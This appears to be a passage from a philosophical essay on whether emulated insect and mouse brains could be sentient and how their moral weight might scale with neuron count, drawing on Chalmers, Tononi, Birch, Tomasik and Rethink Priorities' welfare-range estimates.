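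Longer-lasting changes are more persuasive. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) cut off or burned one foot of some ants, then put injured and uninjured ants on a plate that slowly heated up. Four days after the injury, ants with an amputated foot sped up at 36°C, while uninjured ants sped up at 38°C, a temperature healthy ants avoid when they have a choice. This resembles the way a mild touch can hurt a person with nerve damage. The burned ants didn't speed up until 40°C, but judged by the share of time they spent moving, they reacted at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants. The result is therefore fairly clear for amputation but not for burns.

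Bees also seem to have something like moods. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which bees learned that a blue target held sugar water and a green one did not, then hesitated when shown a turquoise one. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to the turquoise target faster, as if they were more optimistic, and this effect depended on dopamine. In another experiment, bumblebees repeatedly went out of their way to roll small balls that brought them no food. Young bees did this more than old ones, and the young of many vertebrates also play more. Some fruit flies also seem to enjoy riding a small carousel.

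Chittka and colleagues also give a good reason for caution. Many animals stop trying to escape a shock once they have learned that they can't. This looks like despair, but headless cockroaches and rats with severed spines do it too. However, antidepressants relieve this state in some intact insects, and would probably not do so in an animal whose brain was disconnected. Chittka and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes insect experience increasingly probable but doesn't prove it. *Phenomenal interface theory* argues that lists of suggestive behaviour will never satisfy people without a theory of how and why insects would be conscious. A probability of around a third that an adult fly feels anything seems defensible, but so do much higher and lower figures.

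The evidence for sentience is stronger in some of the animals that modellers are likely to emulate first than in others. Birch thinks it irresponsible to ignore the possibility of sentience in adult insects and adult vertebrates. He places insect larvae and nematode worms such as *C. elegans* in a lower category, for which the evidence is too weak but further research could change that. He also says the larval stages of vertebrates need more study. These include the zebrafish larva, which researchers often use for whole-brain recording.

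### Whether organisation is enough

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for the second premise in a 1995 paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Adapted to a woman looking at an apple, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of her brain, organised exactly like the original, would experience nothing.
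2. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she behaves as before.
3. They repeat this until no neurons remain. By the first step, she now experiences nothing.
4. So her experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, or faded along the way.
5. It is hard to believe that one neuron among billions could switch off a whole mind.
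6. If her experience faded, at some stage the apple looked faintly pink to her while she sincerely insisted that it was bright red. She would be thinking clearly and be wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing.
7. Neither outcome is credible, so the silicon copy probably does have experiences.

Chalmers also imagined a woman looking at an apple while a switch moves control back and forth between part of her brain and its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, the apple would look red to her and then, say, blue each time the switch was flipped. But she could not notice the change, because both parts send the same signals to the rest of her brain.

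The argument is somewhat weaker for mice. Its sixth step relies on the woman's beliefs about her own experience, and a mouse may have no such beliefs, so its pain could fade without leaving it mistaken about anything. The best answer is probably to make the argument for humans first. If silicon can support a woman's pain, someone who denies that it can support a mouse's has to explain why pain would require living tissue in a mouse but not in a human.

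Another gap concerns the hardware. Chalmers's surgeons replace each neuron with a separate chip, while in an emulation a few processors take turns computing all the neurons. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he tried to close this gap with another gradual series. Tiny demons replace the neurons and pass messages to one another. One demon then takes over the work of two, and so on, until a single demon runs around updating written records for the entire brain. He argued that the pattern of causes survives in the records, and that no step looks like the one at which experience would end.

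John Searle rejected this kind of conclusion in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that we should no more expect a simulated brain to have a mind than expect a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched. Even a program that copied the firing of every neuron, he wrote, would reproduce only the pattern of the firing and not the brain's physical power to cause mental states.

The storm example shows that an accurate simulation can lack some properties of the original, but it will have others. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess computer really plays chess, because both activities consist in going through the right pattern of steps. Rain, however, makes things wet because of what water is made of. Searle's example leaves open whether pain is more like wetness or addition. Chalmers's replacement series is at least a reason to think it is more like addition.

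According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, the obstacle to an emulated animal feeling anything is the computer's hardware. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a single whole. Φ (phi) measures this by how much of the system's influence on its own past and future states would be lost if the system were cut where the cut mattered least. Neurons in the cortex affect thousands of others and receive signals back from them, so a cut would destroy much of that influence. A transistor in an ordinary chip affects only a few others at each tick of the clock.

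Tononi and Christof Koch concluded in 2015 that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". The program makes no difference, because Φ is a property of the physical machine. On this theory, an emulated mouse would feel practically nothing on the GPUs priced earlier, although it might feel something on hardware with a separate, physically connected unit for each neuron. Intel's brain-inspired Hala Point would probably not qualify, because each of its processing cores computes many neurons in turn. Anyone who accepts the theory must therefore conclude that the experience disappears somewhere along Chalmers's line of demons, even though the animal's behaviour stays the same.

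The theory also has awkward consequences. Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates that does nothing interesting would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. That label seems too harsh, but the theory is very hard to apply. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10^90 ways, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so nobody can compute even the worm's exact Φ by checking every division.

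Others think a mind has to be alive. In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive by predicting and controlling internal conditions such as temperature and blood chemistry, and that emotions are how an animal perceives this regulation. In *Metazoa* (2020), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith stresses metabolism and the electrical rhythms that sweep across whole brains. A program can calculate what such a rhythm would do without producing one in the computer. Neither view rules out feeling in insects, since they are alive, and both men signed the New York Declaration.

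A modeller could give the emulated dog a simulated body whose blood sugar falls when it doesn't eat. Seth would probably answer that nothing is at stake for this body. A living dog's cells have to work constantly to avoid falling apart, but the emulation's stored state stays as it is until somebody changes it. This difference is real, and it is why an owner can pause the emulated dog overnight.

It is less clear why that difference should matter to feeling. The liver and the brain circuits that adjust the pupils are alive, but as far as anyone knows, they feel nothing. So life can't be enough to make a process felt, though it may be necessary. Every being known to be sentient is alive, but all of them are also products of evolution, and few people conclude from this that only evolved beings could feel.

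Mandelbaum's objection is more specific. In *Everything and More* (2022), he grants that the computational theory of thinking is plausible, but offers reasons to prefer a biological theory of consciousness. He suggests that converting signals between electrical and chemical form might matter to consciousness. An emulation could track every simulated molecule that crosses a synapse without converting anything. A chip that took in and released real neurotransmitters might be a better candidate for consciousness. But signals that cross gap junctions involve no chemical step. Nobody has shown that these connections contribute less to experience, and it isn't obvious why they should.

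None of these objections refutes the second premise, and Chalmers's argument doesn't prove it. Even people who accept it disagree about how detailed an emulation must be to feel anything. Birch told 80,000 Hours that reproducing the general kind of computation might be enough, or that an emulation might have to reproduce every process, including those inside single neurons. He takes the first possibility seriously but still thinks a living animal is more likely to be sentient than its emulation.

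### Which omissions would remove feeling

Whether an emulation can satisfy the third premise depends on how much detail matters. Some of that detail lies within single neurons. *C. elegans* swings its head from side to side as it follows a smell. One part of a single neuron's axon tracks the head's position, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two signals to steer the worm. Birch uses this example to show that even a worm's nerve cells do more than fire or stay silent. If a modeller replaced that neuron with a single voltage and adjusted other connections until the emulated worm steered properly, the emulation would reproduce the worm's behaviour without part of its organisation.

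Leaving out neuromodulators is probably the omission most likely to remove feeling while preserving much of the behaviour. Male crickets that lose fight after fight enter a long-lasting state resembling depression, and drugs that act on serotonin make them more resilient. The sugar-fed bees' optimism depended on dopamine. A model without neuromodulation, such as the 2024 fly model, might still feed and groom but have nothing like a mood. People who take morphine sometimes report that they still notice a pain but no longer mind it. An emulated mouse might similarly pull its paw away from a hot plate without anything feeling bad. Longer tests might reveal this, because an animal that didn't mind the plate would have less reason to avoid it the next day.

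Leaving out plasticity would have a narrower effect. When a fruit fly loses a leg, the injury kills some of the inhibitory neurons in its nerve cord, and for three weeks afterwards the fly tries to escape warmth it used to ignore. Vorjans and colleagues cite this work, along with a study of two versions of one protein in fly larvae. One version, in the nerves of the body, detects dangerous heat. The other, mainly in the brain, makes the larva oversensitive after an injury. A connectome shows neither the protein nor the cell deaths that an injury would cause. An emulation with fixed connections could not develop chronic pain, but this doesn't rule out pain in the moment, since people who can no longer form new memories still feel pain.

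Whether an emulation must include bodily states is more controversial. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a forum post, claims that an emulation need not simulate the regulation of the body, because only the computations that produce mental states matter. This argument is inadequate for animals, since much of what a mouse feels probably concerns hunger, warmth, breath and injury. But a simple program could supply the signals that the mouse's brain needs from a body. A commenter on the post observed that an emulated person would know that pain no longer protected them from anything, but a mouse could not know this, so a simulated burn might frighten it as much as a real one.

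Omissions can also make an emulation's life worse, so low fidelity doesn't guarantee that it feels less. Healthy nervous systems have pathways that dampen pain, and the injured flies became oversensitive because they lost inhibition. An emulation that included the pathways that carry pain but left out those that dampen it might suffer more than the original animal.

Different theories give different reasons to doubt that the mouse cortex simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer feels anything. The simulation includes nothing below the cortex, so on Merker's view it lacks the structures that produce feeling. Birch's rule for brain tissue grown in laboratories also counts against the model. He would take the possibility of sentience seriously once such tissue had a working brainstem that produced cycles of sleep and waking, and he says an artificial equivalent of the brainstem would also count.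 Someone who thinks feeling depends on the cortex can't dismiss the model for lacking those structures and has to object to its guessed wiring instead.

### What behaviour can show

Suppose a company's emulated fly grooms a burned antenna. How strongly this suggests that the fly feels pain depends on how the company built it. If engineers adjusted the model until it matched videos of injured flies, it would groom the antenna whether or not it worked like a fly inside. Birch calls a similar difficulty with chatbots the gaming problem. Language models learn from human writing, so they can talk convincingly about pain without feeling any. Birch argues that researchers should discount signs of sentience that a system could have learned to imitate.

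Behaviour that nobody built in is better evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fly reproduces the organisation that matters, and it then shows several complex responses to injury. If engineers fitted it to recordings of those responses, it would show them either way, and the probability stays at 50%. Now suppose that they used only wiring and molecular data. Such a fly might show the responses 60% of the time if it had the right organisation and 10% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

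0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on choosing behaviour that a poor model would be unlikely to show. In 2014 OpenWorm, a project to emulate *C. elegans*, connected an early model of the worm's nervous system to a Lego robot. The robot stopped when something stimulated its nose, although nobody had programmed it to. But many crude circuits would also stop a robot in front of an obstacle.

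A better test could copy an experiment that Robyn Crook published in 2021. She let octopuses choose between two chambers, then injected some of them with acid while they were in the one they preferred. Those octopuses avoided that chamber afterwards. When she later gave them a local anaesthetic in the other chamber, they came to prefer it, while octopuses injected with only salt water did not. Researchers could do much the same with an emulated fly by injuring its simulated body and silencing the affected nerves only while it was in one part of its virtual cage. If the fly learned to seek out that part, and its builders had not drawn on such experiments, it would probably be treating the relief as worth having.

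Even a perfect result would support only the third premise. Searle, Tononi and Seth would all expect an accurate emulation to seek relief exactly as the living fly does, but would still deny that it felt anything, so no experiment on its behaviour can show that they are wrong.

Because that disagreement may never end, Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes setting it aside for practical purposes and asking "Is it a sentience candidate?" instead of "Is it sentient?" A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to show what might harm the system and how people could prevent that harm.

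Birch considers neuron-by-neuron emulations of insects, fish and mice that live in virtual worlds or control robots. If one of them behaves in the ways that made the living animal a candidate for sentience, he thinks we must count the emulation as a candidate too. He accepts that sentience might depend on details finer than an emulation has to copy, but thinks people should not risk assuming that it does. Even a perfect emulation of *C. elegans* would not qualify, because the living worm doesn't. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI.

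His standard refers to behaviour, so it needs the same protection he demands for chatbots against systems being fitted to produce that behaviour. Copying the neurons provides some protection, as long as engineers don't then tune them to produce the behaviour on the list. Emulated animals can meet the second condition more easily than most software, because biologists already know a good deal about what harms a mouse, while nobody knows what would be bad for a language model, if anything is.

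### Multiplying the premises for a fly and a mouse

People who have to plan for emulated animals may still want a number for p, the probability of sentience in the formula for expected moral size. The figures below are illustrative and come from no survey or experiment. They concern a future emulation that has passed demanding tests. For the fly, suppose a 35% chance that the living animal is sentient, a 50% chance that organisation is enough, and a 60% chance that the emulation reproduces the right level of it. For the mouse, suppose 98%, 50% and 50%, because its brain is much harder to copy:

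fly: 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 10.5%
mouse: 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 24.5%

Multiplying in this way treats the premises as independent, and they probably aren't. If a broadly similar organisation is enough for feeling, an insect's very different brain is more likely to have it, and a fairly simple model is more likely to copy it. The next table splits the same figures according to what sentience requires:

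| What sentience requires | Chance this is right | Living fly is sentient | Fly emulation has what it requires | Living mouse is sentient | Mouse emulation has what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right broad organisation | 25% | 50% | 90% | 98% | 80% |
| The right organisation, including chemistry inside neurons | 25% | 30% | 30% | 98% | 20% |
| Living tissue or special hardware | 50% | 30% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

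Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 13.5% for the fly and leaves the mouse at 24.5%, because a living mouse is almost certainly sentient whichever row is right. So although the living mouse is nearly three times as likely to be sentient as the living fly, the emulated mouse is less than twice as likely as the emulated fly.

These are the chances that all three premises are true. The chance that an emulation feels anything could be somewhat higher, because one that failed to reproduce the original's organisation might still feel something.

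Today's fly models would score much lower. If the chance that the emulation meets the requirement is 10% in the first row and zero in the second, the fly's total falls to 1.25%.

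## How much a small emulated mind would count

Even if we were certain that an emulated fly felt pain, its pain might count for less than a mouse's. Emulating a fly takes little computing power because it has so few neurons, and many people think that having few neurons also lowers an animal's moral weight. There could then be very many emulated flies that each matter very little, and their combined moral weight could be large or small.

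### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its number of neurons, N, and that an hour of its welfare has a moral weight proportional to N^a. The exponent a says how fast weight grows with brain size. If a is 0, every sentient animal has the same weight. If a is 1, an animal with a hundred times as many neurons counts a hundred times as much, and if a is 0.5, it counts ten times as much. A fixed budget buys a number of hours proportional to 1/N, so

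moral weight bought by the budget ∝ (1/N) × N^a = N^(a − 1)

A human has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse and 614,000 times as many as a fruit fly. The table shows how much moral weight the price of one hour of an emulated human would buy in emulated mice or flies, with the human hour as 1. The last two columns also allow for the chance that each emulation is sentient, using the earlier illustrative figures of 24.5% for the mouse and 13.5% for the fly, and the 25% that the same method gives for a human.

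| Exponent a | Mice | Flies | Mice, allowing for doubt about sentience | Flies, allowing for doubt about sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,230 | 614,000 | 1,200 | 330,000 |
| 0.4 | 71 | 3,000 | 70 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 780 | 34 | 420 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.0007 |

Without the allowance for doubt about sentience, flies rank above mice, and mice above humans, whenever a is below 1. When that doubt is included, flies and mice rank equally at an a of about 0.9, and flies rank last at 1. If a fly had only a 1.25% chance of being sentient, the same chance given for today's models, mice would rank above flies once a passed about 0.5.

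Prices on the earlier estimates are not exactly proportional to neuron count. $40,000 pays for one hour of an emulated human, about 900 hours of a mouse, or two to four million hours of a fly. At a = 1, the mouse hours would be worth about three-quarters of the human hour. The fly hours would be worth between three and seven human hours, because flies have fewer synapses per neuron.

These prices leave out the cost of a body and surroundings. If that cost is B per hour and each neuron costs c per hour, a brain with N neurons provides moral weight per dollar in proportion to N^a / (cN + B). For any a between 0 and 1, this is highest when the brain costs a/(1 − a) times as much as the body and surroundings. If a = 0.5 and the body and surroundings cost ten cents an hour, the brain should also cost ten cents an hour, which is roughly the cost of a honeybee's. The very smallest minds may therefore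 provide less weight per dollar than somewhat larger ones, even if small minds are generally good value.

### What could set the exponent

The case for a = 0 starts from how things seem to the animal. In Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant*, Brian Tomasik imagines a man called Harry exercising to music with a slightly sore knee. Harry's brain produces 500 signals of enjoyment and 50 of pain, and he hardly notices the knee. A snail called Sam is approaching a mate, with five signals of enjoyment, when a shock produces 50 of pain. Sam has as many pain signals as Harry, but for Sam this is one of the worst moments in recent memory. If how much a pain matters depends on where it falls in the animal's own range, brain size makes no difference.

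This reasoning has absurd results when taken to its limit. Many processors contain a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instructions the program will need next. Each guess is either right or wrong, so a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to the circuit, yet nobody thinks this matters as much as a lion eating a zebra alive. Counting only minds above some minimum complexity would exclude the circuit, but then a tiny difference in complexity could take an animal from no moral weight to full weight.

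Tomasik leans towards an exponent between 0 and 1, and suggests 0.4. He bases this figure on an intuition that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons, and 100,000^0.4 is 100. There are also biological reasons to think that small brains do more with each neuron. Large animals need extra neurons to control larger bodies, and they use many more to sharpen their senses. Biologists who counted distinct behaviours found 59 in honeybee workers, 22 in moose and 123 in bottlenose dolphins.

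An exponent of 1 would make sense if many small parts of the brain each contributed to feeling independently. A forum post, *On Moral Scaling Laws*, gives the example of minicolumns, narrow columns of cells that repeat across a mammal's cortex. If each minicolumn produced its own share of pleasure or pain, doubling their number would double the total.

Tomasik doubts that injuries work this way. A rat's brain might contain parts equivalent to a thousand insect brains, but when the rat hurts its paw, most of those parts carry on as before. He imagines a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any moment. A punch in the face raises that to 200,000, so it adds the suffering of 100,000 parts rather than a million. But over ten ordinary minutes, the brain contains a million times as much suffering as one insect that suffers a tenth of the time. The numbers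 are invented, but the example suggests that the right exponent might be lower when a laboratory is deciding whether to burn an emulated mouse's paw than when it is deciding whether to run the mouse at all.

Exponents above 1 would fit a theory on which feeling comes from interactions between different kinds of parts. With two kinds, doubling the number of each gives four times as many pairs. *On Moral Scaling Laws* also describes how moral weight could grow exponentially with brain size. A mouse that lost a random 3% of its minicolumns would presumably still be sentient. If every possible remaining 97% also counts as a mind while the brain is whole, the mouse contains an astronomical number of overlapping minds, and a human contains vastly more.

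That last argument is hard to accept, because the overlapping subsets share nearly all of their activity, so counting each one counts the same pain repeatedly. Bostrom's insulation test supports this objection, since it requires two experiences to have parts that could respond to different inputs independently. Most of the plausible reasons favour an exponent between 0 and 1, which would make small emulations count for more relative to their size than large ones, but these reasons don't narrow the range much further.

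### Neuron counts as a substitute for moral weight

People who need a number often just count neurons, which sets a at 1. Shriver examined this practice for Rethink Priorities in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*. Its supporters want a rough measure that economists and charities can use now, and don't claim that neurons are valuable in themselves. Scientists can at least count neurons, and the counts put familiar animals in the order most people expect, from humans down through chimpanzees, dogs and chickens to flies. Economists usually give animals no weight at all, which is probably a bigger mistake than giving them too little.

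In Shriver's example, someone can raise the welfare of either 10 humans or 5,000 chickens by two points each on a ten-point scale. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so under neuron-count weighting each point for a chicken counts 1/390 as much. The humans gain 20 units. Shriver puts the chickens' gain at 12.82 and concludes that the method favours the humans, but he leaves out the two points per chicken. The correct figure is 5,000 × 2 / 390, or about 25.6, so the method favours the chickens.

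Neuron counts also have deeper problems. They would rank an elephant above a human. A brain's capacity to process information also depends on its connections, firing rates and energy supply, and much of that processing has nothing to do with welfare. Nor does more brain tissue or activity always mean more pain. People with chronic pain usually have less tissue in the regions linked to pain, and a program that researchers trained in 2013 to recognise physical pain from brain scans relied on falls in activity in some places as well as rises in others.

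More neurons might let an animal distinguish finer differences in pain. Shriver reports two possibilities from the philosopher Henry Shevlin: the extra gradations might fit between the same best and worst feelings, or push those extremes further apart. Only the second would make a larger-brained animal's worst pain worse, and Shriver finds no particular reason to favor it. Intelligence might even reduce suffering, because people can sometimes use it to lessen pain.

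Shriver's most useful objection for emulated animals is a thought experiment in which someone replaces one connection in a simple circuit with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The circuit does what it did before, so it is hard to believe that it now matters more. Evolution removes most such waste from living brains, but the makers of an emulation can decide how many modelled neurons it has. If neuron counts determined moral weight, a company could halve the moral importance of its emulated mice by merging neurons that do the same job, even if the mice behaved and felt the same as before.

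Rethink Priorities concluded that neuron counts should not be the only measure of moral weight, but could be one component of a combined score.

### Welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* defines an animal's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time, relative to the same difference for a human. A range of 0.5 means, roughly, that the animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as a human's. The estimates assume that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

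Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the researchers identified functions of pleasure and pain, such as guiding decisions and learning, and listed traits that might show how well an animal's feelings can serve those functions. They searched the literature for more than 90 such traits in 11 farmed species and combined the results in several models. They left out four of the models, including one they thought might look biased towards animals, and ran the rest many times with randomly drawn values. Finally, they adjusted the results for differences in how fast animals may experience time and for the probability that each species is sentient.

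| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Honeybee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The chicken's median is about 130 times what its neuron count would give. Neuron counts alone would give the medians for the chicken and the bee only if a were about 0.2. At the bee's median, the price of one emulated human hour would buy emulated bee time worth about 6,000 human hours, though on the low estimate that time would be worth nothing. The 6,000 figure already allows for doubt about whether living bees are sentient, so it needs a further discount only for the chance that an emulation loses whatever sentience a living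 bee has.

A commenter on the forum page *What is a welfare range?* made a similar calculation for living animals, using calories instead of dollars, and found that feeding bees seems to produce much more welfare than feeding humans. The commenter added that this was only one factor among many and not a reason to fill the universe with bees.

Several factors probably make the method's estimates too high. It scores most traits as present or absent, so a hen that looks after her chicks gets the same credit for parental care as a human. Researchers also rarely publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait. But the method treats missing data as evidence that an animal lacks the trait, which lowers the scores of little-studied species. Rethink Priorities found it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but saw no principled way to correct the result.

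The assumption that only feelings matter seems to make less difference. Friendship or knowledge might also make a life go well, and most animals have less of these than humans do. But Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain make up so much of welfare on most theories that the choice of theory would probably change the gap between humans and animals less than tenfold. A tenfold cut would still leave the bees worth 600 human hours.

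### Degrees of sentience

These figures treat sentience as something an animal either has or lacks. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that it comes in degrees. He imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and stored energy. It compares each reading with its usual level, sends the most unusual one to the rest of its program and adjusts its behaviour in response. The robot roughly fits the theory that information becomes conscious when a brain broadcasts it widely, but few people would call it conscious. Tomasik calls it marginally sentient because it does a crude version of one of the many things that sentient brains do, without the others.

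Tomasik adds that if sentience had switched on suddenly during evolution, two wholly unconscious parents must once have had a child who grew up to be conscious. He sees no sign of such a jump between animals whose brains differ only slightly, though small changes can have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes.

If Tomasik is right, the probability of sentience, p, and the moral weight, w, are hard to separate. Someone who gives an emulated fly a 13.5% chance of being sentient might partly mean that it would feel only faintly. If they then give the fly a low weight because its mind is simple, they have discounted it twice for the same simplicity. His view also gives programs like the Doom fly a tiny weight instead of none.

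An older attempt to put minds on a scale is the "sentience quotient", which the writer Robert Freitas proposed in a magazine article about alien minds. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, wanted to compare any thinking systems in the universe, whatever their material. As Tomasik gives it, the formula is

SQ = log10(I / M)

where I is the number of bits a brain processes each second and M is its mass in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times as much processing per kilogram.

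Despite its name, the quotient is a poor guide to moral weight. It measures information processing relative to mass, so two identical mice together have the same score as one. Moving an emulated mouse to chips that weigh a tenth as much would raise its score by one point without changing anything it feels. Freitas thought that very intelligent aliens might have no emotions, in which case a being could score highly and have no welfare.

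### Equal interests and unequal status

People who agree about how much a mouse feels can still disagree about how much that feeling counts. Under Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, equal interests count equally, whatever the species. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he wrote that "in suffering, the animals are our equals", which Shriver says some might read as giving a shrimp's pain the same importance as a relevantly similar human pain. But the principle doesn't imply that a shrimp can suffer as intensely as a human. It is compatible with any exponent that reflects only how much animals feel.

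Shelly Kagan rejects equal consideration. He thinks an interest should count for more when it belongs to a being with higher moral status, and that status depends on psychological capacities, according to the summary in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). Suppose that a burn causes ten units of suffering in a human and five in a mouse. Singer would count them as ten and five. If the mouse's status were a tenth of the human's, Kagan would count the human's suffering as ten units and the mouse's as 0.5.

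This adds a second exponent to the budget formula. If the intensity of feeling grows as N^b and status grows as N^c, then a = b + c. If b is 0.2, as the welfare ranges suggest, c would have to reach 0.8 for mice to stop being better value than humans. A mouse's pain would then count about 1/300 as much as an equally intense human pain. Anyone who accepts the welfare ranges but thinks that discount is too large should expect emulated mice to be better value even if status comes in degrees.

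Graded status also raises problems when applied to people. If more complex minds have higher status, it is hard to see why an adult with a severe intellectual disability should have the same status as other adults. And if status can rise without limit, a sufficiently advanced machine could have higher status than everyone. Rethink Priorities considers such views very hard to defend. The two positions are harder to separate in practice than in theory, though. In his essay for Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that there is no neutral way to measure suffering, so a judgement that a mouse suffers less may already include a judgement that it matters less.

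Other philosophers object to adding pains together. In 1977 John Taurek argued that the pains of different people don't combine into a larger pain, because nobody feels the total. The budget formula multiplies the weight of one fly by the number of flies, and on his view that number has no moral importance. Each fly's pain would still matter to that fly, but a million flies with mild discomfort could never outweigh one person in agony.

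Taurek's view is hard to hold consistently, because it gives no reason to save a thousand mice from a burn rather than one. A more moderate view is that harms add up only when they are similar enough in severity, so the weight of one animal matters more than the total. If a = 0, a fly's worst pain is as bad as a human's, and large numbers of flies could outweigh a person. If a = 0.5, a fly's worst pain is about 1/780 as bad as a human's, and perhaps no number of flies could outweigh a person.

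### Whether small animals gain more from resources than humans do

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources, and they call such beings "super-beneficiaries". They describe nine ways a digital mind might become one, and emulated animals fit some much better than others.

Emulated animals are cheap to keep and quick to copy. Their wants are also easy to satisfy, since giving a mouse virtual food, warmth and company costs little more than leaving it hungry. Running a mouse fast could give it more hours of life per dollar, if engineers can solve the communication problem. But Shulman and Bostrom expect designers to give digital minds more pleasure than evolution allows, less pain and no boredom. A faithful emulation inherits the original animal's pains and limits, and it becomes less of an emulation as its makers remove them.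 Emulated animals also do poorly on theories that value knowledge, moral virtue or achievement.

The remaining route depends on the size of the mind. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger (a below 1 in the budget formula), vast numbers of tiny minds give the greatest total welfare. If it grows faster (a above 1), a few giant minds are better. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds gave the most welfare for their cost. The fixed cost of a body and surroundings is one reason a middle size might be best, but on the figures above that size is closer to a bee's than to a human's.

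They also point out that much of a brain seems to add little to welfare. Sighted people use a great deal of cortex for vision, yet blind people are no less aware. So designed minds unlike any animal's may produce the most welfare for the resources they use. If so, emulated animals would produce welfare more efficiently than humans but less efficiently than other minds engineers could build.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the argument confuses individuals with groups. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a single being, but one of their reasons for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be numerous. The objection is especially relevant to flies. At a = 0.5, the average dollar spent on running a fly produces far more welfare than a dollar spent on a human. But once a fly has two cents' worth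 of computing and some virtual fruit, more money does almost nothing for it, so any further spending would have to go toward creating another fly.

Whether that is worth doing depends on whether creating a happy being is good in itself. Many people think morality is about making existing beings happy rather than creating more happy beings. On that view, someone with $40,000 has no reason to spend it on two million hours of contented fly life. Some versions of the view still hold that creating a miserable being is wrong. People who accept one of these versions can ignore the formula as an argument for making emulations, but not as a warning about harm, because emulating a suffering animal would also be cheap.

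### Small probabilities and large numbers

Multiplying these quantities can make a small chance of sentience outweigh almost anything. With enough emulated flies, even a one-in-a-billion chance that they feel pain would give them more expected importance than all living people. Many people think a calculation with this result is mistaken, whatever numbers go into it. Philosophers discuss a similar case called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing it over look worthwhile.

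The simplest reply is that the probability of sentience need not be tiny. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting it below 30% for adult pigs, chickens, carp and salmon, or below 1% for the adult invertebrates it studied. Even if a living insect has only a 1% chance of being sentient, an emulation with a 30% chance of keeping that sentience has about a one in 330 chance of being sentient. People buy insurance against much less likely events. The reply is weaker for an emulated worm, or for a game program built around part of a fly's brain, because the probability might be far lower.

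Ignoring every probability below some threshold would avoid Pascal's mugging, but it could also let many small risks add up to a large one. A company that ignores risks below 1% could approve a thousand unrelated projects, each with a 0.9% chance of causing terrible suffering, and be almost certain to cause it at least once. The risk from a thousand copies of one emulated fly would not add up in this way, because the copies' chances of being sentient are not independent.

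Another reply is that unlikely possibilities can favour small brains as well as large ones. Shriver discusses the idea that large brains contain many conscious parts, each with its own moral weight. Some people argue that even a small chance of this should dominate the calculation, which would greatly favour humans over flies. Shriver answers that other improbable claims with huge consequences may favour small animals and cancel out this advantage. They may not cancel it exactly, though, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

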